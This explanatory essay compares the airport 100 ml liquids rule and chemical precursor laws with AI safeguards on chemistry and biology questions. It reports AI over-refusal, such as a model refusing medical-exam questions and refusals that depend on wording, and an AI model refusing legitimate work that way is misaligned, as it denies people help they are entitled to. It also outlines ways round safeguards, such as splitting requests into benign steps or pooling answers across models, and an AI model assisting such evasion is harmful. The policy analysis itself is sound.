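# The Airport Liquids Rule and Limits on AI Help with Chemistry and Biology

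## What is being compared: the liquids rule, precursor controls and AI safeguards

For about twenty years, most of the world's airports have limited liquids in hand luggage to containers of no more than 100 millilitres. The limit dates from a 2006 plot to bring down airliners with liquid explosives. Scanners at the time could not tell dangerous liquids from harmless ones, so the authorities restricted nearly all liquids. The rule is a quantity cap, which limits how much of a substance a person may have. Officials can apply it without identifying the substance.

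AI developers now face a similar question about whether to restrict requests that look harmless, as the airport rule restricts liquids. Most of the answers AI models give about chemistry and biology help students, doctors and researchers, but a few might help someone make a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, states that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Restricting harmless-looking requests might reduce the danger, or it might be security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without reducing the danger enough to matter. The comparison also includes the laws on selling certain chemicals and the checks that makers of synthetic DNA run on their orders, since both deal with ordinary goods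 that a few buyers might misuse.

### Three problems that look like one

The phrase "restricting harmless things to stop harmful ones" covers at least three different problems, and a solution to one may do nothing for the others.

One problem is detection. When a check can't tell a harmful item from a harmless one, the options are to limit the quantity, which limits the damage, or to find a better test. Airport liquids were a problem of this kind, and so is some of the trouble with AI models. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 pairings of a model with the software that lets it work as an agent, using biology tasks that were either routine or concealed a hazard. Refusals depended more on the wording of a request than on the underlying biology, so routine work described in alarming words could be refused and a hazard described in bland words could go unnoticed. The hazardous tasks did differ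 from the routine ones, so a better detector could have told them apart.

The combination problem is different because items that each pass inspection become dangerous when someone puts them together. Suppose a firm announces that the five people in a team earn 40,000 on average. One of them leaves, and the firm announces that the other four earn 38,000 on average. No one's salary can be worked out from either figure alone, so an inspector who checked each one separately would pass both. But five times 40,000 is 200,000 and four times 38,000 is 152,000, so the person who left earned 48,000. Checking each figure more closely would not have prevented this. Someone has to keep track of what the firm has already released.

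The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, addresses this problem by counting each component of a weapon as a weapon, even if its owner stores the parts separately, as the treaty's watchdog explains in OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, describes two forms of the same problem. Users may spread a harmful request over steps that each look benign, or a model may work out something dangerous from training material that contained only benign pieces.

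The danger also depends on the intent of the person asking. A courier and a burglar may both ask when the people next door will be out, using the same words and wanting the same true answer, so studying the question won't tell them apart. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes intent in its definition of a weapon, which covers any toxic chemical or precursor unless its holder means it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine.

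Intent is hard to establish even with a full record of what someone asked. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips (2026) reported for CNN that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use. The cases the company described involved working scientists. Some had hidden the purpose of their work, which is suspicious, but Anthropic still could not be certain whether they meant harm or were doing legitimate research.

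*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to picture how much of biology these limits affect. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 test questions and sorted them into three groups. A model should refuse 249 of them to any general user, because the topics are few, narrow and potentially catastrophic. It should answer 144 for everybody. The other 149 concern dual-use research, and a model should answer them for a verified scientist but not for an anonymous user. This is the only group in which the right response depends mainly on who is asking. The counts reflect how the team built its test and don't show real-life proportions, since only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge is of the catastrophic sort, according to the paper. *BioTIER* also describes the boundary as a gradient at present.

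### Precursors, language models and classifiers

A precursor is a chemical with lawful uses that can also be turned into an explosive, drug or weapon. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) describes bomb-makers working in makeshift kitchen laboratories with easily obtained chemicals, and lists attacks in Paris, Brussels and Manchester among those in which terrorists used such explosives. But a ban on all sales would affect many people with good reasons to buy. Guidelines from the Standing Committee on Precursors (2024), the expert group that helps the Commission apply the EU's rules, note that private individuals may have a legitimate interest in these chemicals, such as a hobby. The EU's regulation therefore aims to limit the general public's access and to have suspicious transactions reported all along the supply chain. Precursor controls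 apply before a bomb has been made, when a shopkeeper sees only an ordinary product and a customer.

A language model is a program that learns from examples to produce text. During training, developers run huge amounts of writing through a network of connected units. Each time the network predicts the text badly, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold much of what the writing contained. The model learns chemistry and biology from the textbooks, research papers and web pages mixed in with the rest of the training material. Developers later train the model to behave in particular ways, such as refusing certain requests. This changes what the model does with its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place.

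*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that three AI models scored well above human experts on a multiple-choice test of chemistry relevant to weapons. The experts had scored 43.3%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.4% and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 78.9% and 77.2%. These models date from December 2024 to mid-2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them. A multiple-choice score measures what a model can recognise, but it is weak evidence of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it.

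Much of a model's knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate work and deliberate harm. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that the hazardous and benign parts share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect. A list of forbidden words will therefore not separate them.

AI developers place classifiers around their models. A classifier is a program that checks a request or an answer and determines whether to block it. The simplest kind looks for words on a list. Others are language models that developers train on labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful. Classifiers can also sort training material, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used both kinds in sequence to do this. The word list came first, and more than 90% of documents contained too few of the listed terms to need another look. A trained classifier then checked the rest to reduce false positives,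 which are harmless items that a filter flags as dangerous.

False positives matter more than one might expect, and the reason is the base rate: the share of all people or requests that are in fact malicious. Here is an invented case. A service receives a million requests, of which ten are malicious. Its classifier catches nine in every ten malicious requests and wrongly flags one in every hundred harmless ones, which sounds respectable. It flags nine malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so a person checking the flags would have to read about 1,100 of them for each real find. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake, then

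share of flags that are malicious = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, the number of flags the checker reads per find depends mostly on *f*. If the classifier in the example caught every malicious request, the checker would still read about 1,000 flags per find. If it instead made a tenth as many mistakes on harmless requests, the number would fall to about 110. No one knows the true base rate for requests about biology. Anthropic's 35 research efforts were suspected cases, and some or all of them may have been innocent.

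Over-refusal, in which an AI model refuses a legitimate request, happens even with ordinary material. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that an Anthropic model refused the kind of questions medical students get in exams, as well as textbook cases of inherited metabolic disease. Anthropic describes its biology and chemistry classifier as aimed at something far narrower, and says it affects under 5% of sessions on average. The researchers tested the model from outside and could not establish whether that classifier caused the refusals, so their results do not show any particular filter's error rate.

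A quantity cap avoids this arithmetic because it doesn't require guessing who is malicious. It imposes the same small inconvenience on every passenger.

### Technical and societal safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum divides defences against biological misuse of AI into technical and societal safeguards. Developers apply technical safeguards in the model or around it. Some change the model itself, for example by removing hazardous documents from its training material or by training it to refuse. Others screen requests and answers with a classifier, or check who may use the service. Societal safeguards operate outside the model and the place where it runs, through physical controls, supply chains, law, and cooperation between organisations. For example, DNA companies screen their orders, sellers of specialised equipment verify their customers, laboratories vet their staff, and governments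 control exports.

On this division, the liquids rule and the precursor laws both resemble societal safeguards, since they restrict physical things, whereas a filter on a model's answers restricts text. Anyone who uses the liquids rule to argue about AI filters is therefore comparing two different kinds of safeguard, and it isn't obvious that what works for physical things will also work for text.

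The Forum wants both families, mainly because no single layer is reliable. Several imperfect layers can still work well together if they fail independently. If two layers each miss one attempt in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one attempt in a hundred gets past both. But if whatever defeats the first also defeats the second, one in ten still gets through. Two safeguards that read the same text could easily share a weakness. A supplier who checks a customer's identity before shipping an order is less likely to share it, because the supplier relies on different information.

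The brief's other reasons are less comfortable for the association's own members, whose technical safeguards have limits and vary widely in effectiveness. Those safeguards may even become obsolete as models get cheaper, if other developers release equally capable models without any. This admission is hardly self-serving, even if an association of AI companies may have an interest in asking the rest of society to share the work. The brief lists safeguards without saying which combination works best.

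### Features that decide whether a cap can work

Everyone who boards a plane passes through a checkpoint at a known time, with a bag that an officer can open, and anything that did not come through with the passengers is not in the cabin. Precursor laws have no such checkpoint, because shops are scattered and purchases can be weeks apart, which helps explain why the EU relies on reporting. For an AI model, it is unclear whether the equivalent of the bag is a single question, a conversation, or everything a person has asked anyone in a year.

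Airports can also cap the volume of liquid, which is easy to measure, and less liquid generally means less danger. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the type and amount of a holder's chemicals must fit the peaceful purpose, so an implausibly large stock is itself a sign that something is wrong. Dealing with text in the same way would require some measure of an answer that rises with the danger, as volume does with a liquid.

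A limit that makes up for a missing detector can be lifted once detectors improve. Shannon Airport in Ireland installed 3D scanners in 2021 and, after upgrading them, dropped the 100 millilitre limit on 7 September 2026. It now allows containers of up to two litres (Corry, 2026, *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres*). *BioSecBench-Refusal* expects a comparable change in AI safeguards, from screening words to reasoning about the biology itself. That would help with detection, but it would not distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones.

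Last, alternative sources of supply can help both legitimate users and attackers. A passenger who surrenders a bottle of water can buy another past the checkpoint, which is a large part of why the rule is bearable, but a would-be attacker must not be able to replace an explosive the same way. With AI, both kinds of user can turn to another model. Marshall and colleagues warn of "safeguard arbitrage", in which someone collects from several models what no single model would provide. Anyone can also download open-weight models and run them outside the developer's control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot recall such a model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Both of the DeepSeek models that outscored the chemistry experts are open-weight.

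## How the airport liquids rule works and why it is being lifted

British police arrested 24 people on the night of 9 August 2006 over a plan to blow up airliners flying from the United Kingdom to North America. The plotters meant to carry aboard liquid explosives disguised as soft drinks. Reports of the number of aircraft ranged from three to twelve, and *Nearly 25 years after 9/11, here’s how terrorist attacks transformed airport security* (Yamat, 2026) puts it at seven. Courts later convicted several of the men of conspiracy to murder.

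The 2006 plot involved a peroxide-based explosive. It is often confused with the Bojinka plot, an earlier plan to bomb airliners in the mid-1990s, which used nitroglycerin. Kip Hawley drew the same distinction while he ran the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and persistent critic of airport security, interviewed him by email and published the exchange as *Interview with Kip Hawley* (2007). Hawley said that TSA officers already trained to find the Bojinka explosive, but that the 2006 plotters had designed theirs to get past the equipment and procedures of the time. This helps explain why airports knew about liquid explosives for a decade before limiting liquids, and then did so overnight.

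The police stopped the plot by watching the suspects for months, with more than 200 extra officers from other forces and no help from an airport checkpoint. A senior British official said at the time that the suspects had not yet bought airline tickets and that some had no passports. John Pistole, who was deputy director of the FBI in 2006 and ran the TSA by 2010, wrote on the TSA blog that the men would very probably have killed hundreds of people if nobody had discovered them. He may well be right, but that is a reason to value the surveillance. The liquids rule came afterwards and is meant to stop a later group that the police fail to notice.

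### From a total ban to a one-litre bag

The X-ray machines at most checkpoints in 2006 produced flat pictures. Each point in the picture recorded how much of the beam the bag's contents had absorbed along one line, so a thick layer of a weakly absorbing material could look the same as a thin layer of a strongly absorbing one. A phone charger behind a bottle also changed the reading. Scientific American's *Heathrow dropped its 100-ml liquids rule. This scanner tech made it possible* compares these pictures to shadow puppets, in which shampoo and a dangerous liquid could be hard to tell apart.

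Better tests existed, but they were too slow to use on everyone. Pistole explained in his TSA post that officers could have told the liquids apart only by taking each one out of its bag and testing it, which would have brought checkpoints to a halt. The authorities therefore began by banning liquids altogether.

Britain's ban covered more than liquids. Calder recalls in *Airport security rules* that passengers could take little more than a purse or wallet into the cabin, and that on transatlantic flights even pens counted as liquids because of the ink. Nursing mothers could bring milk for a baby if they tasted it in front of security staff. Passengers had to put everything else in the hold, and the baggage systems could not cope with two or three times the usual number of items. Heathrow came close to a standstill. The American ban on liquids lasted about six weeks, according to Fortune (2025),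 and Britain eased its ban after three months.

Several governments and national laboratories meanwhile tested how much liquid they could safely let through. Hawley told Schneier they had learned that a small enough container of any liquid was not a serious threat. If that is correct, an officer can decide whether to allow a bottle labelled "shampoo" by its size, without knowing what is in it. The limit they chose was 100 millilitres, or 3.4 US fluid ounces.

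The limit applies to the size of the container, so a half-empty 200 millilitre bottle fails even though its contents would fit in a bottle that passes. An officer can read a container's size off its label, while measuring the contents would take time and equipment.

The rule also limits each passenger to one transparent, resealable bag holding a litre, or a quart in the United States, and all the small containers must fit inside it. Without this second limit, someone could carry fifty small containers. Hawley said the bag limits a passenger's total without officers having to count bottles. Pistole added that it puts all the liquids in one place where officers can get a good look at them. Americans call the rule 3-1-1, for 3.4 ounces, one quart-sized bag and one bag per passenger.

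Some people need more than the cap allows. The European Commission's *Liquids, aerosols and gels* lists exemptions for medicines and special diets, including baby food. Passengers may also carry duty-free drinks in a sealed bag that shows tampering, with the receipt inside. These exemptions weaken the main advantage of a quantity cap, which is that nobody has to identify the liquid. Staff must either take the passenger's word for what is in a large medicine bottle or test it. The EU eventually chose testing and gave airports until 31 January 2014 to start screening medicines, special foods and sealed duty-free purchases with equipment made to detect liquid explosives. The Commission described this as the first step towards replacing the restriction with screening for everyone, since it had always meant the restriction to be temporary.

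### Schneier's objections and the agency's replies

Schneier thought the exemptions defeated the rule because anyone willing to lie about a bottle's contents could bring in more than the cap allowed. Hawley replied that officers had begun checking exempt items with hand-held devices that could recognise dangerous liquids through a factory-sealed container, and with test strips for opened bottles. He said this would "help close the vulnerability", effectively conceding that there was one. He gave no figures on how often the devices were right.

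Schneier also pointed out that a failed attempt cost an attacker nothing. Officers call the police when they find a gun, but when they find a large bottle they throw it away and let the passenger through. Someone carrying a dangerous liquid could therefore keep trying until an officer missed it. If officers miss a share *m* of oversized bottles, the chance of getting at least one through in *n* attempts is

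1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

As a hypothetical example, suppose officers miss one in ten attempts. One attempt has a 10% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is 52%. If the first failure led to an arrest, the chance would stay at 10%.

Hawley replied that attempts do have consequences. An officer who finds a passenger or a bag suspicious can question the passenger and search further, and an officer who only throws away a bottle has decided that its owner is no threat. This only partly answers the objection, because any consequence then depends on the officer noticing something besides the bottle, and a calm attacker with an ordinary-looking drink may not seem suspicious.

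The two men also understood the rule differently. Schneier treated it as a search for one explosive among millions of harmless bottles, so to him every confiscated bottle of water was a false alarm that made nobody safer. Hawley treated it as a cap on bottle size, so an officer who removed a large bottle of water had applied it correctly. Schneier mocked officers for tossing seized liquids into a pile beside the screening station, which nobody would do with suspected explosives. But under a cap, officers remove large bottles because checking each one is impractical, not because they suspect them. Part of Schneier's complaint still stands, because the cap has to stop attackers too, and that depends on how many large bottles officers miss.

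No one outside the agency could say how many that was. Schneier cited a Denver test in which 90% of weapons got past the screeners. Hawley called such figures wrong or extremely misleading, because the agency's testers use inside knowledge to pick a weakness and then exploit it repeatedly until the agency fixes it. A high failure rate on such tests does not show how often screeners would miss a weapon carried by an ordinary attacker. But Hawley would not discuss the results in detail, so his readers had no better figure.

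People most often objected that several passengers could each carry an allowed amount of liquid and pool it after the checkpoint. This combination problem resembles the worry that people could pool an AI model's answers across accounts. Hawley said he could not go into specifics, but that the agency's explosives research showed pooling was "not a viable option". Three years later, Pistole wrote in a TSA post that top explosives experts generally agreed it would be nearly impossible to make pooling work on an aircraft, and he cited how volatile such liquids are.

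Both replies on pooling, and the claim that a small container of any liquid is harmless, depend on work that the agency has not published. The agency has a reason for secrecy, since a full account of which attacks fail would also help people work out which ones succeed. But this means that the most important facts about the rule come from the agency that enforces it. Hawley also mentioned that the caps allowed for "additional security measures" against several people mixing a bomb after the checkpoint, so the agency evidently considered the possibility serious enough to plan for, whatever its research had found.

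Schneier's broadest complaint was that attackers change their methods. Screeners had banned guns, then small blades, then made passengers take off their shoes, and each time the next plot used something else. He suspected that the agency concentrated on shoes and liquids because the public would blame it far more for missing a known method than a new one. Hawley rejected the accusation but agreed with much of the reasoning. He said that he would rather look for people with hostile intent than take away "annoying object by annoying object", but that it would be stupid to ignore methods terrorists were known to be using. He conceded that the agency's work would be security theatre if it only looked for weapons in the few seconds a passenger spends at the checkpoint.

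### Scanners that can tell liquids apart

Hawley expected an automated system for checking liquids "in the near future", but airports waited much longer. They eventually got computed tomography (CT), which hospitals use to see inside the body. A CT scanner turns an X-ray source around the bag and takes a picture roughly every half degree, or about 720 in one rotation. A computer then works out what arrangement of materials would produce all those pictures.

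A simplified bag with four compartments, two above two, shows why the extra angles help. The material in each compartment has a number for how strongly it absorbs X-rays. The upper pair are 1 and 4, and the lower pair are 4 and 1. Each column adds up to 5 when seen from above, and each row adds up to 5 when seen from the side. A bag with 4 and 1 above 1 and 4 would produce the same readings, so the bags cannot be distinguished from these two views alone. A third view, along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, gives 2 for the first bag and 8 for the second, so only one arrangement fits all three readings. The real scanner solves the same kind of puzzle for a very large number of tiny compartments, which lets it estimate what a bottle holds even when a charger is lying on top of it.

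Software then compares those estimates with data on dangerous materials and flags any close match. Officers can rotate the three-dimensional image and examine the flagged items, whereas they once had to look for every bottle. The scanner can still flag a harmless liquid or miss a dangerous one, because it measures density and other clues to composition and does not chemically test the liquid.

The EU's standard for these machines, called C3, covers scanners that check cabin bags with the liquids and laptops still inside. Laboratories working with the European Civil Aviation Conference, a body of European states, test each configuration of a machine, and the European Commission approves it if the test reports show that it detects what it should. Airports using approved C3 scanners could originally drop the liquid limits.

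Some British airports relaxed the 100 millilitre limit early. The government had promised in 2019 to relax the rules at major airports by 2022, and later moved the deadline to 1 June 2024. By then, the new scanners at London City and Teesside had been running for more than a year, and passengers had got used to carrying larger containers. On 9 June 2024, the Department for Transport ordered the airports with new scanners to restore the limit. It called this a temporary move to allow improvements to the equipment.

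The EU followed with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024), which put a 100 millilitre limit on containers screened by any C3 machine approved up to that point, from 1 September. It had already suspended its approval of one scanner configuration in April 2024. The European Commission wrote that technical information, checked by member states and laboratories, showed that the existing configurations needed revision to improve their performance. It described the limit as a precaution that it might remove once revised machines had passed new tests. It did not publish what was wrong with the scanners.

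Calder reports that the scanners raised too many false alarms, mistaking harmless liquids such as sunscreen for serious threats and even reacting to bananas. According to Calder, the industry was more worried that a scanner might pass something dangerous as safe. Staff would have seen false alarms every day, but they would have had little chance of noticing that a scanner missed explosives, because almost no one carries them. A year of smooth running at London City was therefore weak evidence that the scanners worked. Only deliberate tests can reveal whether scanners miss threats, and the same is true of the classifiers that AI developers use.

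The old cap was a convenient fallback because it did not depend on the scanners' ability to identify a liquid. Passengers at British airports with the new machines could still leave their liquids in their bags, as long as each container was small.

Regulators began to lift the limit again in 2025, one manufacturer at a time. Britain recertified scanners made by Smiths Detection in April, and the EU did the same in July, allowing containers of up to two litres. Airports that had bought other makes had to keep the old limit, with no date for new tests. In *Europe’s airports issue stark warning, calling for urgent EU leadership and action* (2025), ACI EUROPE welcomed the EU's decision but complained that it had taken three months longer than Britain's. Its impatience is unsurprising because it represents airports, which had spent heavily on the scanners and wanted to use them. Its more serious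 point was that the EU relies on voluntary cooperation between states, with no guarantee that they all test scanners the same way.

An airport does not have to change its rules when its scanners are approved. A Commission spokesperson said each airport could decide whether and when to do so, the German broadcaster DW reported. In Britain an airport also has to satisfy government inspectors. Birmingham was the first large British airport to relax the limit after the reversal, in the summer of 2025, and Edinburgh was next. Heathrow completed a £1 billion upgrade on 23 January 2026 and now allows two litres. Manchester had new scanners throughout then but was still waiting for permission.

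Baker explains in *The UK's airport liquid rules for 2026* that passengers can leave liquids in their bags at every British airport, but that the permitted size varies. In early 2026, Calder checked ten big European hubs outside Britain and found that only Dublin and Rome allowed two litres. Someone who flies out with a large bottle of sunscreen may therefore have to give it up on the way home.

The United States has moved more slowly, mainly for lack of money. McNeill (2025), the acting head of the TSA, told Congress in *Testimony of Ha McNeill* that the agency had 968 CT machines at 255 of the country's 432 commercial airports (59%). That was only 43% of the machines it needed, which implies a total of about 2,250. She did not expect the TSA to finish installing them until 2043. By August 2025 the machines had reached 285 airports, according to The Spokesman-Review. At a hearing in January,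 McNeill gave a finishing date of 2042, according to *Hearing Report* (2026) by AAAE, an association of American airport executives.

Sununu (2026), who speaks for the main US airlines, told Congress in May in *TSA Modernization* that the CT machines would take until 2049 and the machines that check identity documents until 2042. He seems to have swapped the two dates, since the TSA's own figures give 2042 for the CT machines and 2049 for the identity machines. He said the timetable depends on funding rather than on how fast the agency can install the machines, and that with enough money it could finish by 2029. A House spending bill for the 2027 financial year includes about $226 million for checkpoint CT scanners, according to AAAE's *Airport Alert*.

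American officials have still talked about relaxing the limit. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said in July 2025 that she was questioning it. CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* reported in September 2026 that the TSA was considering a narrower change for members of PreCheck, its programme for travellers it has vetted in advance. FOX 29's *TSA may allow full water bottles through airport security for some travelers* (2026) explains that these members could bring full water bottles through some airports whose scanners can distinguish water from other liquids. The 3.4-ounce limit would stay for everything else.

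That plan combines a better detector with a check on the person. Schneier warned about such checks in 2007, arguing that when a checkpoint has an easy route and a hard route, attackers will try to qualify for the easy one. Hawley agreed that terrorists use people who have no criminal record and are not on a watch list. The water-bottle plan is less vulnerable to this than a simple waiver, because the scanner must still identify the liquid as water.

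### Testing the charge of security theatre

Whether the liquids rule is theatre depends on how much danger it removes and what it costs. A break-even test puts the two together. A measure pays for itself if

cut in the yearly probability of a successful attack × loss from an attack > yearly cost of the measure

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 million passengers a year each lose two minutes to the liquids rule, or 10 million hours in total. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $200 million. Staff time and discarded toiletries add $300 million, bringing the total to $500 million a year. A successful attack would cost $10 billion, counting lives lost, the aircraft and the disruption. Dividing $500 million by $10 billion gives 0.05, so to break even the rule has to cut the yearly probability of an attack by 5 percentage points, which is equivalent to preventing one attack every twenty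 years.

Whether the rule can do this depends first on how likely an attack would be without it, given other defences such as police surveillance and limits on buying chemicals used to make explosives. If the yearly probability would otherwise be 20% and the rule stops half of those attacks, it lowers the probability by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth $1 billion a year, twice what the rule costs. If the probability would otherwise be only 2%, even a perfect rule would save at most $200 million a year, which is less than it costs.

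Schneier's objections can be included in this calculation, because exemptions, repeated attempts and changes of method all reduce the share of attacks that the rule stops. If half of the attackers whom the rule stops succeed in some other way, the 10-point cut in the first example shrinks to 5 points and the rule only just breaks even.

The cap also costs less where passengers may leave small bottles in their bags, because it wastes much less of their time than it did in 2007. If the yearly cost fell to $100 million, a cut of one percentage point would be enough. This is one reason restoring the limit in 2024 was easier to justify than the original rule, at least at airports that kept the other benefits of the new scanners.

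A security measure can also reduce the danger if attackers believe it works. Schneier himself accepted this, telling Hawley that a good deal of checkpoint security is about making potential terrorists think they might fail, and that the agency would do better to maintain that its screeners were good even if they weren't. A show put on for passengers may therefore deter some attackers even when the checkpoint is weak, though it probably has less effect on those who have studied the rule closely.

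No one is known to have brought down an airliner with a liquid explosive since 2006, but this does not show whether the rule works. Suppose the yearly probability of an attack is 2% and the rule does nothing. Alternatively, suppose the probability would be 20% without the rule, but the rule stops nine attacks in ten, which also leaves 2%. In both cases, the chance of twenty years without an attack is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 67%. On the invented figures above, the rule is worth nothing in the first case and $1.8 billion a year in the second.

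Comparing the years before and after 2006 doesn't solve the problem, because intelligence work and other airport checks also changed. Airports that have dropped the limit don't provide a good comparison either, because they replaced it with scanners. Better evidence would come from plotters who admitted abandoning liquids because of the rule, or from independent tests of how often oversized containers get through. The research on small containers and pooling would help most, but governments are unlikely to publish it.

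In 2024, British and European officials, who could see the test results, brought back an unpopular limit after airports had spent tens of millions of pounds to get rid of it. They presumably believed that the cap still stopped something the scanners might miss. But they would have had reason to restore it even if they thought the danger was tiny, because officials expect to be blamed for an attack and to get little thanks for shorter queues.

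## Controls on buying precursor chemicals and their measured effects

The airport liquids rule limits bottle sizes because checkpoint officers can't easily tell what a bottle contains. Precursor laws restrict the sale of known chemicals because of what a buyer might make with them. Unlike the liquids rule, these laws cover ingredients that are not bombs or drugs by themselves, though some are corrosive or poisonous. This makes them a closer match for the idea of withholding harmless-looking answers, and researchers have measured the effects of some of these laws.

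### The EU's rules on explosives precursors

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* has two lists of chemicals. Members of the public may not buy or possess chemicals on the restricted list if they are above a certain concentration. They may buy those on the other list freely, but sellers must report suspicious purchases of anything on either list. When deciding how to treat a chemical, lawmakers consider how much of a threat it poses, how much of it people trade, and whether a weaker version would still serve its lawful purpose while being much less useful for explosives. Where such a version exists, the restriction has very little effect on most householders.

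Each EU country can either ban the public from buying the restricted chemicals or license some buyers. Countries can license only certain chemicals, and only up to a second, higher concentration limit. The EU concluded that private individuals have no legitimate use for a few of the others. The European Commission lists 16 member states with a ban and eight with some form of licensing. Portugal's licensing covers one substance and Sweden's covers four. For Austria, Germany and Spain, the Commission names the national law but does not state which approach it takes.

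Professional users can still buy restricted chemicals, so sellers have to establish who is a professional. Under the regulation, this depends on the purpose of the purchase. A farmer who buys a chemical for the farm is a professional user, however small the farm, but the same farmer buying it for a hobby is a member of the public. Sellers must ask professional customers to declare what they will use the chemical for. An online seller has to verify a private customer's identity and then the licence, for instance by having someone inspect the licence on delivery. Online marketplaces, which only connect buyers and sellers, don't have to check identities, but they must have procedures for detecting and reporting suspicious transactions.

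A transaction is suspicious if all the relevant factors, taken together, give reasonable grounds to suspect that the buyer intends to make explosives illegally. Sellers must report suspicious sales of a chemical at any strength, whether the buyer is a professional, another company or a member of the public. These reports may lead the police to a plot. Sellers also keep records of their transactions, because a bomb-maker may wait a long time between buying a chemical and using it, and the records may help the police trace the buyer after an attack.

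This is hard for a shop assistant, who has to judge a stranger's intentions from a short conversation. Figures from the EU's similar rules on drug precursors suggest that sellers report only a small part of the chemicals diverted to illegal use. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), which accompanied a proposal to reform those rules, 16 member states received 324 reports of suspicious transactions in 2023. Three of these countries received about two-thirds of the reports, and seven other countries received none. In the same year, authorities recorded 1,900 seizures of precursors diverted from lawful trade. The gap is wide, although the two figures don't give a detection rate, since one report might concern several shipments and a company working with traffickers is unlikely to report itself. One cause may be that national authorities share their guidelines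 on spotting suspicious transactions only with companies they trust. This presumably keeps the guidelines from traffickers, but it also leaves many honest sellers unsure what to look for.

In November 2025 the European Commission was still evaluating whether the explosives regulation works. The regulation replaced a 2013 law, which the EU credited with helping to reduce the threat but which had not "adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". The Commission held a public consultation from 31 March to 23 June 2025. The evaluation was due by 2 February 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148*. In its security strategy, *ProtectEU* (2025), the Commission promised to propose a revision of the regulation in 2026.

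In the consultation, the European Commission asked how serious the threat from "alternative explosives precursors" was and how to control them. The questions suggest officials worry that bomb-makers who cannot get a restricted chemical may look for one that is not on the lists. The Commission had already raised the possibility in July 2024 of extending the rules to other high-risk chemicals, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website that follows EU legislation.

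### Lists and purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists specific chemicals, but it also covers unlisted ones through the general purpose criterion, a rule that the holder's purpose decides whether a chemical is a weapon. The rule applies even to chemicals that were unknown when governments negotiated the treaty.

The 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, shows why the criterion matters. The attackers used a nerve agent that was on none of the treaty's lists, but the treaty still banned it because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. Member states agreed to add that family of agents to the lists in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. If the treaty had relied on lists alone, it would not have covered the agent until then, more than two years after the attack.

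The criterion can't replace the lists, though. The treaty's three lists group chemicals by how dangerous they are to its aims and how much lawful use they have. They determine what governments must declare and how closely international inspectors watch the plants that handle each chemical. An inspector can compare a factory's stocks with its declaration, and a customs officer can compare a label with a list. But neither can tell what an owner plans to do with a drum of solvent by looking at it, and officials often have no evidence of purpose until someone has acted.

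The EU's explosives regulation also defines suspicious transactions by what the buyer intends, but only for chemicals on its two lists. Under the regulation, shops have no duty to report a suspicious purchase of anything unlisted, although the Commission can quickly add chemicals to the reporting list when it sees an urgent need.

### Evidence from illegal drugs

Attacks with homemade explosives are so rare that it is hard to measure how sales restrictions affect them. The effects of restricting drug precursors are much easier to study because drug markets operate all the time and changes in them show up in street prices, hospital records and arrests. Governments have also restricted drug precursors at many different times and places.

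In mid-1995, the American authorities cut off a large part of the supply of precursors for methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines halved, admissions for treatment fell by 35%, and use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55%. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within eighteen months. Property crime and violent crime did not fall substantially even while the drug was scarce.

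Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted the sale of certain cold medicines because people were using them to make methamphetamine at home. The states limited how much each customer could buy and made shops keep the medicines out of customers' reach. Most also required identification, and 24 required shops to keep a logbook of buyers. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) used the differences in when states introduced these restrictions to study their effects.

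A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated what the laws achieved, because police were already finding fewer laboratories across the country before most of the laws took effect. Suppose police in one state find 20 laboratories a month before a new law and 10 afterwards, while in a state without the law the number falls from 20 to 15. Only the extra fall of 5 can be attributed to the law. Dobkin and colleagues made this comparison across all the states, month by month, and also allowed for each state's own long-term trend.

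The laws reduced the number of laboratories by an estimated 36%. The number of the largest laboratories fell by only 22%, which could have been due to chance. These figures count only the laboratories that police discovered, because the total number is unknown. The logbooks may have helped police find more of them, because some departments visited people whose names kept appearing. In that case, the true reduction would be larger than the estimate. For example, if half of all laboratories closed but police became 10% better at finding the remainder, discoveries would fall by only 45%.

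The laws had no visible effect on how much methamphetamine people took. There was no change in the share of workers who failed a drug test, the share of hospital patients with signs of the drug, or the number of arrests for possessing or selling drugs of this type. The price moved by less than $3 from an average of $49 a gram, which was well within the range of chance. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all.

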